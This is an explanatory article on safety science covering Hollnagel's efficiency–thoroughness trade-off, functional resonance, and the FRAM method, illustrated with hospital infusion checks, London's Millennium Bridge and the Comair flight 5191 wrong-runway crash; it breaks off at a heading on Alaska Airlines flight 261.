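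A team of clinicians and specialists in safety, computing and human factors met roughly once a month from September 2018 to May 2019. They walked through the process twice, and the clinicians demonstrated the pumps and computer systems. The team then divided the work into 38 functions, looked for those where performance varied most, and asked what conflicting demands explained the variation.

| What staff sometimes did | What they gained | What it cost or risked |
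|---|---|---|
| Gave a drug on a doctor's spoken order | Urgent treatment could start at once | The nurse had to make sure a written order followed |
| Used a vein access site in poor condition | A vital drug was not delayed | Infection |
| Ran an infusion faster than normal | A line became free for another drug | Staff had to consider the effect on the patient |
| Did a double check together, in part, or not at all | Fewer interruptions to other work | An error was more likely to get past both nurses |

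More discipline would not have been enough to get every infusion double-checked. A second nurse was supposed to check each one before it started, but nurses were also supposed to stay with their own patients, and they could not always do both. Checking together also let nurses discuss the patient and notice how a colleague was coping, which a strict independent check would not.

Staff cut checks selectively, based on the drug's risk and the nurse's experience. A trainee giving a high-risk drug would get a thorough check, while an experienced nurse giving a low-risk one might get a brief confirmation. Either nurse could ask for a fuller check if something felt wrong. Two nurses were supposed to listen to a spoken order for a high-risk drug, but one was enough for a low-risk drug. If the nurses judge risk accurately, this is similar to the worker who checks only the fifth of jobs that contain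 most of the faults.

Furniss and colleagues' findings are good evidence of why staff take these shortcuts, but they don't show that the shortcuts made patients safer than stricter checking would have. The study did not measure what happened to patients, and it deliberately left out the usual kinds of failure, such as giving the wrong drug. The investigators were also the participants, and one nurse did most of the clinical work on the analysis.

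The unit had also eased the trade-off by buying some high-risk drugs already prepared, which saved the nurses time and made the contents of bags and syringes more consistent. Someone still had to prepare them carefully, but could do so away from the ward. Leveson recommends this kind of solution, in which designers reduce the conflict between productivity and safety instead of leaving staff to manage it. She accepts that it costs more. For example, tubes that can't fit the wrong connector prevent a dangerous mistake, but universal connectors are cheaper.

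Designers can also remove a shortcut that people need. Furniss and colleagues warned that a system that blocked any drug without a written prescription could be disastrous in an emergency.

### Can the principle be refuted?

In its simplest form, the ETTO principle can't be refuted, because it is nearly arithmetic. Nobody can use the same minute twice. Similarly, a household can't spend the same money on both rent and food, but we can't infer from this how much it spends on either. The principle becomes informative only when someone adds a claim about whether people will favor efficiency or thoroughness, when, and with what result.

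Such claims are hard to assess because it isn't always clear which choice is thorough and which is efficient. Drawing on 145 documents, Duddy and Wong (2021) concluded in *Efficiency over thoroughness in laboratory testing decision making in primary care* that ordering tests is often the efficient choice, though it may seem the more thorough one. It saves the doctor from thinking hard about whether the patient needs a test, or from arguing with a patient who wants one. Duddy and Wong could not tell whether doctors who resist the pressure to test were deciding more thoroughly or just following a different rule of thumb.

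Their reading is plausible because they were classifying the decision rather than the test. It also means the same framework can fit both a doctor who orders the test and one who refuses it.

One of Hounsgaard's examples has a similar problem. Six doctors had to mark referrals as "urgent" or "normal", but each added further grades, such as "urgent +", without knowing that the others did too. She classifies this as "It normally works", although a doctor who adds grades seems to be taking more care over the referral. With 17 rules to choose from, an analyst can nearly always find one that fits.

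Hindsight makes this worse. Hollnagel complained that people are expected to have been thorough whenever efficiency turns out badly, and he held that making the trade-off is "never wrong in itself". But someone who looks for ETTO rules in an accident report also knows the outcome. In a passage on Goodreads' *The ETTO Principle Quotes*, he warned that what accident investigators look for largely determines what they find, and this applies equally to investigators who look for trade-offs.

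Thoroughness can also create risks, so the analyst has another way to explain a bad outcome afterwards. *Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines* (Grant and Guthrie, 2017) compared how eight British general practices handled prescriptions. Some chose a slower approach that they considered safer, but it sent more requests to doctors whose schedules were already full. If a patient there came to harm, an investigator could blame a rushed check or an overloaded doctor, and either explanation would fit ETTO.

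A fair test would have to define in advance what counts as preparation and what counts as doing, and measure both before anyone knew the outcome. On a hospital ward, for example, researchers could time the double checks for several months. ETTO implies that as the ward gets busier, either the checks will get shorter or other work will fall behind. If neither happened even at the busiest times, and staff were not working longer or harder, that would count against the claim that preparation and doing compete in practice.

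Researchers could also give some staff more time. If those staff still skipped the same checks, habit or a belief that the checks are useless would explain the shortcut better than a shortage of time. Hollnagel could reply that effort is limited too, and Hounsgaard's list of resources does include mental effort and fatigue. But unless Hollnagel said beforehand how to measure effort, this reply would make the principle impossible to test.

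To test Hollnagel's claim that success and failure come from the same processes, researchers could give experts records of ordinary work with the outcomes removed. If the experts could reliably pick out the jobs that went wrong, failures would have a recognisable pattern of their own, which would count against the claim. Finding more skipped checks before failures than before successes would not be enough to refute it. In the illustration, every fault that gets out follows a skipped check, but so do thousands of good jobs.

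The most useful test of ETTO may be whether people can use it to predict the shortcuts staff will take. Patient Safety Solutions called it "a great concept looking for a useful application", and thought it would be most valuable to people designing new procedures, who could anticipate those shortcuts. Hounsgaard says she has used it this way, but doesn't report how often her predictions came true. To test them, she could write down which checks she expects staff to drop and which to keep before a hospital introduces a new procedure, and someone else could then watch what staff do.

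## How can ordinary variations combine into an accident?

A skipped check or a late handover usually does no harm by itself. Hollnagel thought accidents can come from ordinary work when small variations in several functions combine and push the variation of one function beyond its normal limits. He called this functional resonance. A function is an activity needed to produce a result, such as giving a drug or clearing a flight to land, whoever or whatever carries it out.

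### The four principles

Hollnagel reached the idea through four principles, which Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, sets out in order.

The first is that success and failure have the same sources. Hollnagel contrasted this idea with a "hypothesis of different causes", which people rely on when they remove the cause of a failure and assume that successful work will continue unaffected.

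Leveson is right that the day of an accident must differ somehow from other days, but the difference need not lie in what any one person did. Two nurses may shorten a check in the same way, while only one of them is holding the wrong drug. Leveson's objection was that different results must have different explanations. She gave the example of her car's brakes, and she is right that their performance has departed from the design if and only if they fail to stop the car.

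The second principle is that adjustments are approximate, because people have to trade thoroughness for efficiency. This explains why the same habit usually works but occasionally fails. Hollnagel added that the imprecision is rarely critical, since people mostly know what to expect and can compensate. Leveson called this "incredibly optimistic", giving the example of a pilot whose engines have all failed, who may understand the problem perfectly but be unable to do anything about it. Her example involves a breakdown rather than an imprecise adjustment, but it shows that people can compensate only if the design leaves them the time and means.

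The third principle is emergence. According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a web page on Hollnagel's method, the variability of normal performance is "rarely large enough" to cause an accident or even to count as a malfunction. But the variability of several functions can combine to produce disproportionately large effects, including a major accident.

Leveson accepted that safety is emergent. An aircraft's weight is the sum of its parts' weights, but its safety depends on how the parts interact. She rejected Hollnagel's claims that emergent outcomes are unpredictable and "non-causal". She argued that they are often predictable, as when designers calculate how many flights an air traffic system can handle, and that Hollnagel himself names their cause. Both objections seem correct, but his account loses little without these claims, because it needs only the weaker idea that no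 single function has to be the cause.

The fourth principle, functional resonance, is meant to explain how variations combine. When variations in two or more functions coincide, they either amplify or dampen each other, and the effects spread through tight couplings. Hollnagel kept this idea of coupling from Perrow's chart. Without the fourth principle, the third would amount to little more than the observation that small things sometimes have large effects.

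### Three kinds of resonance

In physics, resonance means that a system swings further when pushed at some frequencies than at others. Small pushes at the right moments build up a large movement, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. Damping limits this movement by draining energy away. If a structure has 1% of the minimum damping that would prevent it from swinging, a rhythmic push at its natural frequency moves it about 50 times as far as a steady push of the same strength.

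Stochastic resonance is a different effect, in which random noise improves the detection or transmission of a signal. Suppose a detector responds only above a level of 10, and a signal rises and falls between 0 and 8. Without noise, the detector never responds. With some noise, it responds now and then, mostly when the signal is near its peak, so its responses follow the signal's rhythm. With too much noise, it responds all the time and the rhythm is lost. McDonnell and Abbott (2009) explain in *What Is Stochastic Resonance?* that the name comes from this best, intermediate level of noise, because a graph of performance against noise has a peak, as does a graph of a structure's response against frequency. The effect requires a nonlinearity, such as the detector's threshold.

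In Hollnagel's 2008 slides, every function varies weakly, and all the other functions form its environment. Their combined variability acts as noise that may push the function's own variability past the point where somebody notices it. Hollnagel did not regard this noise as random, because people adjust their work for a purpose and use a fairly small set of shortcuts, which gives their adjustments some regularity. For example, if every ward in a hospital hurries to discharge patients before the evening, the pharmacy gets all the requests for take-home medicines at once.

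The analogy does not extend to measurement. An engineer can measure a bridge's natural frequency and damping and use them to predict how far it will swing. Hollnagel offers no natural frequency for a hospital, no unit for comparing a late drug with a hurried handover, and no equation for combining them. Functional resonance also has no counterpart to the best level of noise in stochastic resonance.

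Leveson thought the analogy was misplaced and could not find a formal definition of functional resonance in the two books she examined. Hollnagel's 2018 guide does define it, as noticeable variability that can happen when several approximate adjustments coincide. This definition names the result but doesn't give the conditions under which it will occur.

### The Millennium Bridge

Hollnagel's slides illustrate resonance with London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames. When it opened on 10 June 2000, up to 2,000 people were on it at a time, and it swayed sideways so much that some of them had to hold on to the balustrades. The sway died down when people left or stopped walking. The operators closed the bridge on 12 June.

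*Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two of the bridge's engineers, explains the sway. By chance, enough people's steps coincided to move the bridge slightly. Walking in time with the movement was more comfortable, so people did, and their steps pushed the bridge further. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz and colleagues, 2005) models a similar idea mathematically. In the model, the swaying and the walking in step emerge together once the crowd reaches a critical size.

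This famous explanation is probably wrong about what started the sway. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed observations of about 30 bridges and found little evidence that crowds had walked in step. In the most definitive study, only about 20% of the people kept time with the bridge. The researchers also simulated three kinds of walker, and the bridge became unstable even with walkers who could not change the timing of their steps. Walkers who could fall into step did so after the sway had begun.

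Belykh and colleagues begin their explanation with two people whose steps mirror each other. On a steady bridge, their sideways pushes cancel. If the bridge moves left while their feet are down, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. This leaves a small push in the direction the bridge is already moving. People can add to this push as they try to keep their balance.

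The engineers had measured this push in crowd tests and found that each walker's sideways force was, on average, proportional to the bridge's sideways speed, or F = KV. The bridge's damping resists the movement with a force cV, so with N walkers the net resistance is (c − NK)V. This reaches zero when N = c/K. If each walker cancels 1/200 of the damping, for example, a sway dies out with 190 people on the bridge and grows with 210.

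The bridge's swaying grows mainly through feedback. Its movement changes the forces from the walkers, and those forces increase the movement. This is not simple textbook resonance, because nobody's steps have to match the bridge's natural frequency. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways motions at once, and neither matched the average walking pace.

In one respect, the newer explanation fits Hollnagel's idea better than the old one. The University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* describes the cause as pedestrians trying not to fall over. They made small, sensible adjustments to the conditions they met, without coordinating, and no part of the bridge broke. But the newer explanation also suggests that "feedback" would be a better word than "resonance" for what he had in mind. Leveson similarly wrote that the everyday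 adjustments he described sounded like feedback control, and she wondered whether his idea might fit accidents in which a pilot's corrections make an aircraft's oscillations worse.

The engineers learned that a bridge's past performance under smaller crowds is no guide to how it will behave under larger ones, because it may still sway when the crowd reaches the critical size. The same lesson applies to workplaces. The engineers modified the bridge rather than trying to change how people walk. They designed a system of 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and the bridge reopened in February 2002, according to London Museum's *London's Millennium Bridge*.

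### Nine small delays

The following calculation, which is not Hollnagel's own model, illustrates how much it can matter whether variations coincide. Suppose that preparing a patient for emergency surgery takes nine steps. Each step's duration is normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation of one minute. The patient is in danger if the preparation takes more than nine minutes longer than average.

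For n delays with standard deviation σ, and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the total is

nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first part, nσ², comes from the delays themselves. The rest comes from pairs of steps, and it grows quickly as steps are added, since nine steps already form 36 pairs.

| Correlation between steps | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of passing the limit |
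|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 2.3 minutes | 0.005% |
| 0 | 3 minutes | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 minutes | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 minutes | 9% |

If the steps are independent, about one patient in 740 is in danger. With a correlation of 0.5 between steps, the figure is one in 11, although no single step has become more variable. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if half the variance of every step came from something the steps share, such as how busy the night is. The negative correlation in the first row represents damping, in which staff who notice that one step is running late may hurry the next. Even a slight tendency to do this makes the preparation much safer.

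An investigator who looked for an abnormal step would usually not find one. Suppose a step is abnormal if it is more than three minutes late, which happens to a given step about once in 740 times. With a correlation of 0.5, about nine in ten dangerous delays contain no abnormal step. The total can reach the limit when every step is just one minute late, and any one step is at least that late about one time in six.

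Among other things, the calculation leaves out feedback, in which one delay causes another. A late operation might take staff away to rearrange the rest of the day's surgery, which makes the next operation later too. If every minute of delay causes another half-minute, which causes another quarter-minute, and so on, the original delay doubles. If every minute causes another 0.9 of a minute, the total delay reaches ten times the original. If every minute causes another full minute or more, the delay keeps growing until something else stops it.

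The sum also leaves out thresholds. In a real hospital, a patient who is a minute too late may lose the operating theatre to someone else and wait another hour. Delays are also lopsided, because a five-minute job can run an hour over but can't finish an hour early. Large totals are therefore probably more common than a normal distribution implies.

More importantly, the calculation assumes a correlation without explaining it. A busy night is a shared cause that a conventional investigator could find, and a manager could respond by adding staff. Hollnagel was more interested in functions that affect one another. Such effects don't require correlation at the start, since walkers who were out of step could still set the bridge swaying.

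### Dominoes and layers of defence

Hollnagel presented functional resonance as an alternative to two older models of accidents. In the 1930s, the American safety pioneer Herbert Heinrich compared an accident to five falling dominoes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* lists them as a person's social environment and ancestry, the person's fault, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Removing one domino stops the ones after it from falling.

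The British psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model depicts an organisation's defences as layers, each with weaknesses, or holes. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model to a pub in 1987, where the engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every layer. Some holes are errors by front-line staff, while others are latent conditions, such as poor maintenance, that managers created long before the accident.

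| Picture | What combines | What managers should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominoes** | Events in a fixed order | Find and remove a cause |
| **Layers of defence** | Errors and latent weaknesses | Strengthen the defences |
| **Functional resonance** | Ordinary variations | Monitor variation and dampen it where necessary |

Hollnagel called Reason's layered model "complex linear", meaning that several causes combine but still lead in one direction. Larouzee and Le Coze think this description understates the model. After studying accident reports, including those on the loss of *Challenger*, Reason added a path by which management decisions weaken the defences directly. He wrote that unsafe acts by front-line staff "are not essential", though they are common. His model therefore allows for an accident in which no operator made an error.

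Reason's model still needs holes, which is where Hollnagel differs. In the surgery example, the patient may be in danger even though every step stays within its usual range. A defender of Reason could reply that the hospital's failure to allow for delays is a hole. Nothing rules this out, and Reason admitted that no experiment could refute his model. Unless someone defines what counts as a hole before the accident, the two accounts may differ only in how they describe the accident.

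Correlation between failures doesn't distinguish the two models either. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) described the holes as opening and closing at random, and Leveson criticised the model for assuming that the layers fail independently. At Bhopal, cost-cutting had weakened several defences together. The refrigeration unit was off, and the scrubber and flare tower, which should have dealt with escaping gas, were out of operation for lack of maintenance.

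Suppose a plant has four layers and each fails one day in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together on one day in 10,000. Now suppose the plant is badly understaffed one day in ten, and each layer has a 55% chance of failing on those days and a 5% chance on other days. Each layer still fails one day in ten overall, but all four fail together on about one day in 110. Reason's model allows for this, because the same management decision can open holes in several layers.

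Leveson went further and argued that functional resonance is just another chain of events, with the resonance hidden in the arrow between a cause and its effect. This description fits the surgery calculation fairly well, since the nine delays lead in one direction to a late operation. It fits the bridge less well because the walkers and the bridge moved each other. Someone drawing a chain would have to repeat the same two links for every sway, and would still need the size of the crowd to explain why the sways grew.

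### What the account denies

The defensible part of Hollnagel's account is that an accident can happen without a broken part or a discrete error, though some of his statements go further. This claim still allows that parts break, that people make mistakes, and that either can be among the factors that combine into an accident. The word "rarely" in his third principle also leaves room for a single variation large enough to cause an accident by itself.

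Leveson agrees that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. She has long argued this and thinks most of the accidents she now sees are of this kind, though she attributes them to system design errors. But she disputes how much functional resonance can explain. Corrosion in a tank, a brake-fluid leak and a driver's daydream are not approximate adjustments. These examples refute the unqualified statement in Hollnagel's 2008 slides that accidents result from unexpected combinations of normal variability, but not the narrower claim that some accidents do.

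Even the narrower claim is hard to apply to a real event. Hollnagel's slides include a report on two aircraft that came within 1.6 nautical miles and 400 feet of each other. The investigators found no root cause. Controllers had formed a plan while handing over a sector of airspace, then changed it because they were unsure how it would turn out. Two sectors had conflicting goals, and time was short. Working methods developed over many years were inadequate for this combination of circumstances.

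But the same report mentions breakdowns in coordination, and another investigator might have called one of these breakdowns an error. To choose between the two descriptions, the investigators would have needed to know how controllers normally coordinate, and how much their coordination varies on days when the aircraft stay well apart.

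## How is a functional resonance analysis carried out?

Hollnagel designed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, to describe normal variation in performance. An analyst lists the functions an activity needs, works out how they depend on one another, and looks for places where their variations could combine.

### From accident model to analysis method

Development of FRAM began around 2000, and Hollnagel published the first description in 2004. According to Patriarca (2020), the acronym then stood for Functional Resonance Accident Model because the work had started in safety research. Hollnagel announced the name change in the title of his 2008 slides, and his 2012 book set out the method in its present form.

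Analysts had already begun to use the method to study more than accidents. *Practice*, a page on the method's website, lists safety assessments of a mail distribution centre in 2007 and of medicine handling at a pharmacy in 2008. By 2014 the list included organisational change.

The new name also reflected a different idea of what an analyst produces. An investigator who uses an accident model knows in advance what to look for, which for Heinrich's dominoes is a sequence. Hollnagel wrote in his 2018 guide that FRAM has no such model built in. The analyst uses it to build a model of how an activity normally goes well, and only then asks why one occasion turned out differently. Hollnagel's description slightly understates what FRAM assumes, because the guide also tells analysts to interpret their findings through his four principles, which are themselves claims about how accidents happen.

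### The wrong runway at Lexington

Before dawn on 27 August 2006, Comair flight 5191 was due to leave Lexington, Kentucky, for Atlanta. The controller told the crew to taxi to runway 22, which was 7,003 feet long. They stopped instead at the entrance to runway 26, turned onto it and tried to take off. That runway was only 3,501 feet long and was meant mainly for private and other non-airline flights in daylight. According to *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the aircraft needed 3,744 feet to reach lift-off speed. The jet ran off the end of the runway and hit trees. Of the 50 people on board, only the first officer survived.

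The airport was near the end of a long construction project. A week earlier it had closed part of a taxiway, which changed the route to runway 22. Crews now had to cross the end of runway 26 and continue along a connecting taxiway.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had failed to use the available cues to work out where they were and failed to check that they were on the right runway. The contributing factors it listed were the crew's unrelated conversation while taxiing and the lack of a rule requiring a specific clearance for every runway crossing. In a press release, the NTSB (2007) quoted its chairman as blaming "poor human performance".

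Hollnagel, Pruchnicki and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of Comair flight 5191 with the functional resonance accident model*, thought this explanation fell short. Two of the four authors came from the Air Line Pilots Association, which had made its own submission to the NTSB, so they had a stake in the case. The paper is still a useful example because it shows how an analyst starts. It covers only two functions in detail, so the walk-through below fills the gaps with a simplified version.

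### Identifying the functions

The first step is to list the functions of a normal departure. Hollnagel and colleagues named nine, from reviewing the weather and airport data to taking off. The list does not have to be complete or in order, because later steps reveal what is missing. The 2018 guide recommends starting with four to six main functions and interviewing the people who do the work about their routine, such as what they do when staffing is short.

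The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects:

- Input: what starts the function, or what it transforms.
- Output: the result.
- Precondition: something that must be true before the function can begin, but that does not start it.
- Resource: something the function needs or uses up while it runs, such as fuel, information or skill.
- Control: what regulates the function, such as a procedure, a plan or colleagues' expectations.
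- Time: limits on when the function happens or how long it takes.

Analysts draw each function as a hexagon with one aspect at each corner. They link two functions when the output of one is also an input, precondition, resource, control or time limit of the other. An analyst who fills in only inputs and outputs produces an ordinary flow chart.

Here are five functions from Lexington. The entries in italics follow the published analysis, and the others are simplified additions.

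| Function | Input | Precondition | Resource | Control | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Review airport data** | Flight papers | | Notices of changes at the airport | Rules for flight planning | Before taxiing | Crew's idea of the route |
| **Issue clearances** | Crew's request | | | Air traffic rules | *What one controller can spare* | Clearances to taxi and take off |
| **Taxi to the runway** | Aircraft ready to move | *Airport information and taxi clearance* | *Taxi chart* | *Crew's attention to the route* | | Aircraft at the entrance to runway 22 |
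| **Turn onto the runway** | Take-off clearance | Aircraft at the entrance | *Signs, markings and lights* | Check of compass heading | | Aircraft lined up on runway 22 |
| **Take off** | Aircraft lined up | *Enough clear runway* | Engine power | Speed calls | | *Aircraft climbing* |

Even this small table involves choices. Hollnagel and colleagues treated the taxi clearance as a precondition, but the 2018 guide gives a clearance as an example of an input. Hollnagel says the label isn't necessarily critical as long as the item is somewhere in the model. That is reasonable for a drawing, but it means two competent analysts can produce different models of the same departure.

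Several entries come from functions outside the table, such as drawing the taxi chart and putting up the signs. Hollnagel calls these background functions, meaning that the analyst assumes they don't vary during the activity. Foreground functions are those whose variation could affect the outcome. The analyst has to trace what every foreground function depends on but can stop at the background functions, which keeps the model from growing forever.

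A background function can still have a faulty output. At Lexington, the taxiway marked A4 on the crew's chart had a sign reading A6. This mismatch stayed the same all morning, so drawing the chart is a background function in a study of one departure. It would be a foreground function in a study of how publishers keep charts up to date during construction.

### Describing how outputs vary

In the second step, the analyst describes how each output varies. The simple version uses two scales, timing and precision. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. "Acceptable" means the next function can use the output after some adjustment. An imprecise output is incomplete, ambiguous or wrong, so whoever receives it has to spend time checking or interpreting it.

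When analysts lack better information, Hollnagel suggests assuming by default that technology is stable, that people's performance varies quickly and widely, and that organisations' performance varies slowly but widely. He also advises analysts to describe what could vary before they describe what actually varied, so that the accident doesn't limit what they consider.

The 2008 paper described the variations at Lexington in words. On the guide's scales, they might look like this:

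| Output | Timing | Precision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crew's idea of the route** | On time | Imprecise | The notice about the closed taxiway was missing from the flight papers and from the airport's recorded broadcast |
| **Taxi clearance** | On time | Acceptable | The controller named runway 22, but did not realise the notice was missing |
| **Aircraft at the entrance** | On time | Imprecise | The captain stopped at runway 26 |
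| **Aircraft lined up** | On time | Imprecise | The aircraft faced 266 degrees instead of about 227 |
| **Aircraft climbing** | Not at all | | The runway was too short |

The categories fit the first two rows better than the next two. Crews regularly cope with imperfections such as a missing notice. Stopping at the wrong runway is a mistake by any ordinary standard, even if an analyst calls it imprecise.

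This step also shows that the table is missing a function, the before-take-off checklist. The first officer could have caught the mistake, so the analyst has to ask what he was doing. He was running the checklist, which was longer because this was the crew's first flight of the day, and he had to look down for much of it. He was still working through it when the aircraft stopped at runway 26, where he also spent about ten seconds welcoming the passengers, so the completed checklist counts as late on the timing scale.

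### Following the links

The third step is to trace how variation in one function affects the others. The analyst needs two kinds of description, a model and an instantiation, which Hollnagel illustrated in his 2008 slides by drawing six Lexington functions twice. The model shows every link that could exist in a typical departure, while the instantiation shows only the links that were active in one situation.

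For example, a model of any airline departure would include a link from the first officer's checking to the captain's taxiing. On flight 5191 that link was inactive, or nearly so, because the first officer was busy. The order of events is also part of the instantiation, because the model allows a crew to finish the checklist before or after reaching the runway.

Variation can grow along a link when the next person treats an imprecise output as a precise one. Nothing in the flight papers or the broadcast corrected the pilots' memory of the old route. The mismatch between chart and sign made it harder for them to notice that they were in an unexpected place. The first officer apparently assumed that the captain had brought them to the right runway. He could not see the red sign for runway 26 from his seat, and he told the controller they were ready. The take-off clearance, as the FAA quotes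 it, did not include a runway number.

A link can also damp variation if somebody checks the output against something else. The crew had set a marker on their display to runway 22's heading, and the aircraft was pointing about 40 degrees away from it. Runway 26 was half as wide as runway 22 and unlit. The first officer remarked during the take-off run that it was "weird with no lights", and the captain agreed. But the first officer had said before leaving the gate that lights were out "all over the place" when he flew in on another night. That may have made a dark runway less alarming, much as a leaking valve at Three Mile Island had made a hot drain pipe seem normal.

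This account seems richer than the NTSB's so far, but the taxi route, the signs and the differences between signs and charts can't explain the accident by themselves. The FAA reports that the crews of two other airline jets, which had taxied out minutes earlier, faced the same conditions and reached runway 22 without difficulty. An analyst would need to draw an instantiation for each of those flights and look for links that were active there but not on flight 5191. The obvious candidates are the crew's attention and cross-checking, which the NTSB emphasised.

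Hollnagel and colleagues did not discuss the other two flights, which is surprising because the method takes normal performance as its baseline. They also wrote that their final analysis was too large to present, so readers can't follow it from the missing notice to the crash. Patriarca and Simone (2024), in *Conceptualization of a functional random walker for the analysis of socio-technical systems*, still considered large FRAM models difficult to analyse reliably and proposed borrowing techniques from network theory.

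### Deciding what to monitor or damp

In the fourth step, the analyst recommends which variations to watch and which to reduce. The 2008 paper lists four kinds of barrier for this purpose. The published analysis does not apply them to Lexington, but a physical barrier there could block the closed taxiway, and a functional barrier could prevent take-off until the aircraft's heading matched the assigned runway. Signs and painted lines are symbolic barriers. The rule against unrelated conversation while taxiing is an incorporeal barrier, because it is not physically present at the airport.

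The later version of this step also covers helpful variation. If some captains habitually say a runway's number aloud as they turn onto it, an airline could encourage the others to do the same.

Hollnagel and colleagues criticised the NTSB for recommending mainly stricter compliance and better information, and for not considering how to manage variability. These approaches differ less than they suggest. After the accident, the FAA required controllers to give a specific clearance for every runway crossing. This rule restricts what crews and controllers may do, but it also dampens variability, since a crew that hears "cross runway 26" has another chance to notice where they are. The NTSB had named the lack of such a rule as a contributing factor.

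For monitoring, an airport could count how often notices drop out of the recorded broadcast, or how often crews stop at the wrong entrance. It should also look at what doesn't vary. When the FAA reviewed wrong-runway events from 1981 to 2006, it found five features common to the airports with the most events, including runway ends close together and a short distance from terminal to runway. Lexington had three of the five. An analyst who puts the layout in the background because it is constant could easily overlook it.

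### Adding numbers: sampling the scores

Hollnagel describes FRAM as more qualitative than quantitative, mostly because there is no generally accepted way to express variability as a number. Others have tried to develop one. *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino, 2017) scored the variability of outputs and sampled the scores at random. Hirose's 2020 doctoral thesis at Kyoto University, *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, simulated how working conditions affect each function and how the effects spread.

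| | What is measured | What analysts assign by judgement | What the output means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random sampling** | Nothing | Scores and their probabilities, link factors, scenario weights, the threshold | Which links deserve attention first |
| **Kyoto simulation** | Nothing new; the events come from an accident investigation | Functions, links, scores and weights for working conditions | How well each function holds up under one arrangement of links compared with another |

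Patriarca and colleagues applied their version to runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. They used 24 functions, and three experts supplied the numbers. Each output gets a timing score from 1 (on time) to 4 (not at all) and a precision score from 1 (precise) to 4 (wrong). The score for a link is

V = T × P × a₁ × a₂ × e

where T and P are the timing and precision scores. The factors a₁ and a₂ express how the link affects the next function through timing and precision, and each is 2 if the link amplifies variation, 1 if it has no effect and 0.5 if it damps it. The last factor, e, is at least 1 and rises in difficult conditions, such as when the controller is in poor shape.

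Because performance varies, T and P are not fixed. An output that is typically on time scores 1 in 70% of cases, 2 in 15%, 3 in 10% and 4 in 5%. A Monte Carlo simulation draws scores at random 1,000 times, and a link counts as critical if V exceeds 24 in more than 5% of the draws. The threshold of 24 corresponds to an output that is late (3) but acceptable (2), on a link that amplifies lateness (2), in moderately difficult conditions (2).

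Suppose that a taxi clearance like the one at Lexington is typically on time and precise, and that its link to taxiing amplifies both kinds of variation. In the easiest scenario, e is 1, and V exceeds 24 in about 3% of cases. With the experts' worst rating for the controller's condition, e rises to about 1.4 and that share rises to 6%, so the link becomes critical. But if the experts had set the amplifying factor at 1.7 instead of 2, the share would have stayed at 3%, and nobody has measured which value is right.

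The results for runway incursions pointed to communication between pilots and controllers. The link from that communication to crossing a runway never passed the threshold in the easiest scenario, but passed it in 77% of draws in the worst one. This figure reflects the experts' ratings, which put the link near the top of the list, and doesn't predict how many crossings would go wrong. Patriarca and colleagues used the result to suggest what to monitor, such as whether controllers use standard phrases and full call signs.

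A less obvious limitation is that, in the formula, an output's timing and precision scores don't depend on what happened further upstream. For example, a missing notice about the closed taxiway doesn't change the probability that the crew taxis imprecisely. Patriarca and colleagues join critical links into critical paths afterwards, but they don't combine the scores along a path. The calculation therefore ranks places where resonance might occur but doesn't calculate the resonance itself.

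### Adding numbers: simulating the spread

In Hirose's model, variation can spread from one function to the next. In the first version, each function has eleven working conditions, such as available time and quality of communication, each scored from 0 to 100. The model converts the weighted scores into a "probability of action failure", using an extension of CREAM, Hollnagel's earlier method for assessing human reliability. When this probability changes in one function, some scores in the next function change in inverse proportion. For example, if the probability doubles, an affected score of 80 falls to 40, which makes failure more likely there too.

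Hirose tested the model on American Airlines flight 965, which crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted a late change of runway and were short of time. One pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo, but the computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain.

The simulation had five functions, including talking to the controller and entering the route. All conditions started at 100, and Hirose lowered some of them in five stages to represent what went wrong. With the functions linked as they seem to have been in the accident, the failure probability for entering the route rose from about 0.00002 to 0.2. With a slightly different set of links, it reached only 0.024. Hirose concluded that the procedure was safer when the order of its steps was more explicit.

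This is an interesting hypothesis, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. Hirose picked the second arrangement because its results were so different, and did not show that explicit ordering helps in general. The absolute values mean little, since they depend on weights and scores that the analyst chose. Hirose acknowledged that Hollnagel had since called CREAM obsolete, but Hirose still considered it useful for representing how people trade efficiency against thoroughness.

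The rule for spreading variation also seems too strong. After the first disturbance, poor communication with the controller, that function's failure probability rose about 1,500-fold. Under the model's rule, this increase alone would cut an affected downstream score from 100 to less than 0.1. That probably explains why every function in the accident arrangement got much worse at the first stage and most barely changed afterwards, even though the pilots' most serious difficulties came later.

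In later versions, Hirose repeatedly updated all the functions together and applied the model to steel production and partly automated driving. Time in these simulations is counted in repetitions, not seconds or minutes, so an analyst can see whether one function deteriorates before another, but not how long anyone has to notice and respond.

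## How well does the method explain accidents and predict behaviour?

An analyst can use FRAM to explain a past accident or to predict how people will perform. Explaining an accident is easier to attempt, because investigators have usually gathered most of the facts already. The loss of Alaska Airlines flight 261 is a good example of what FRAM adds to their work.

### The nut that wore out

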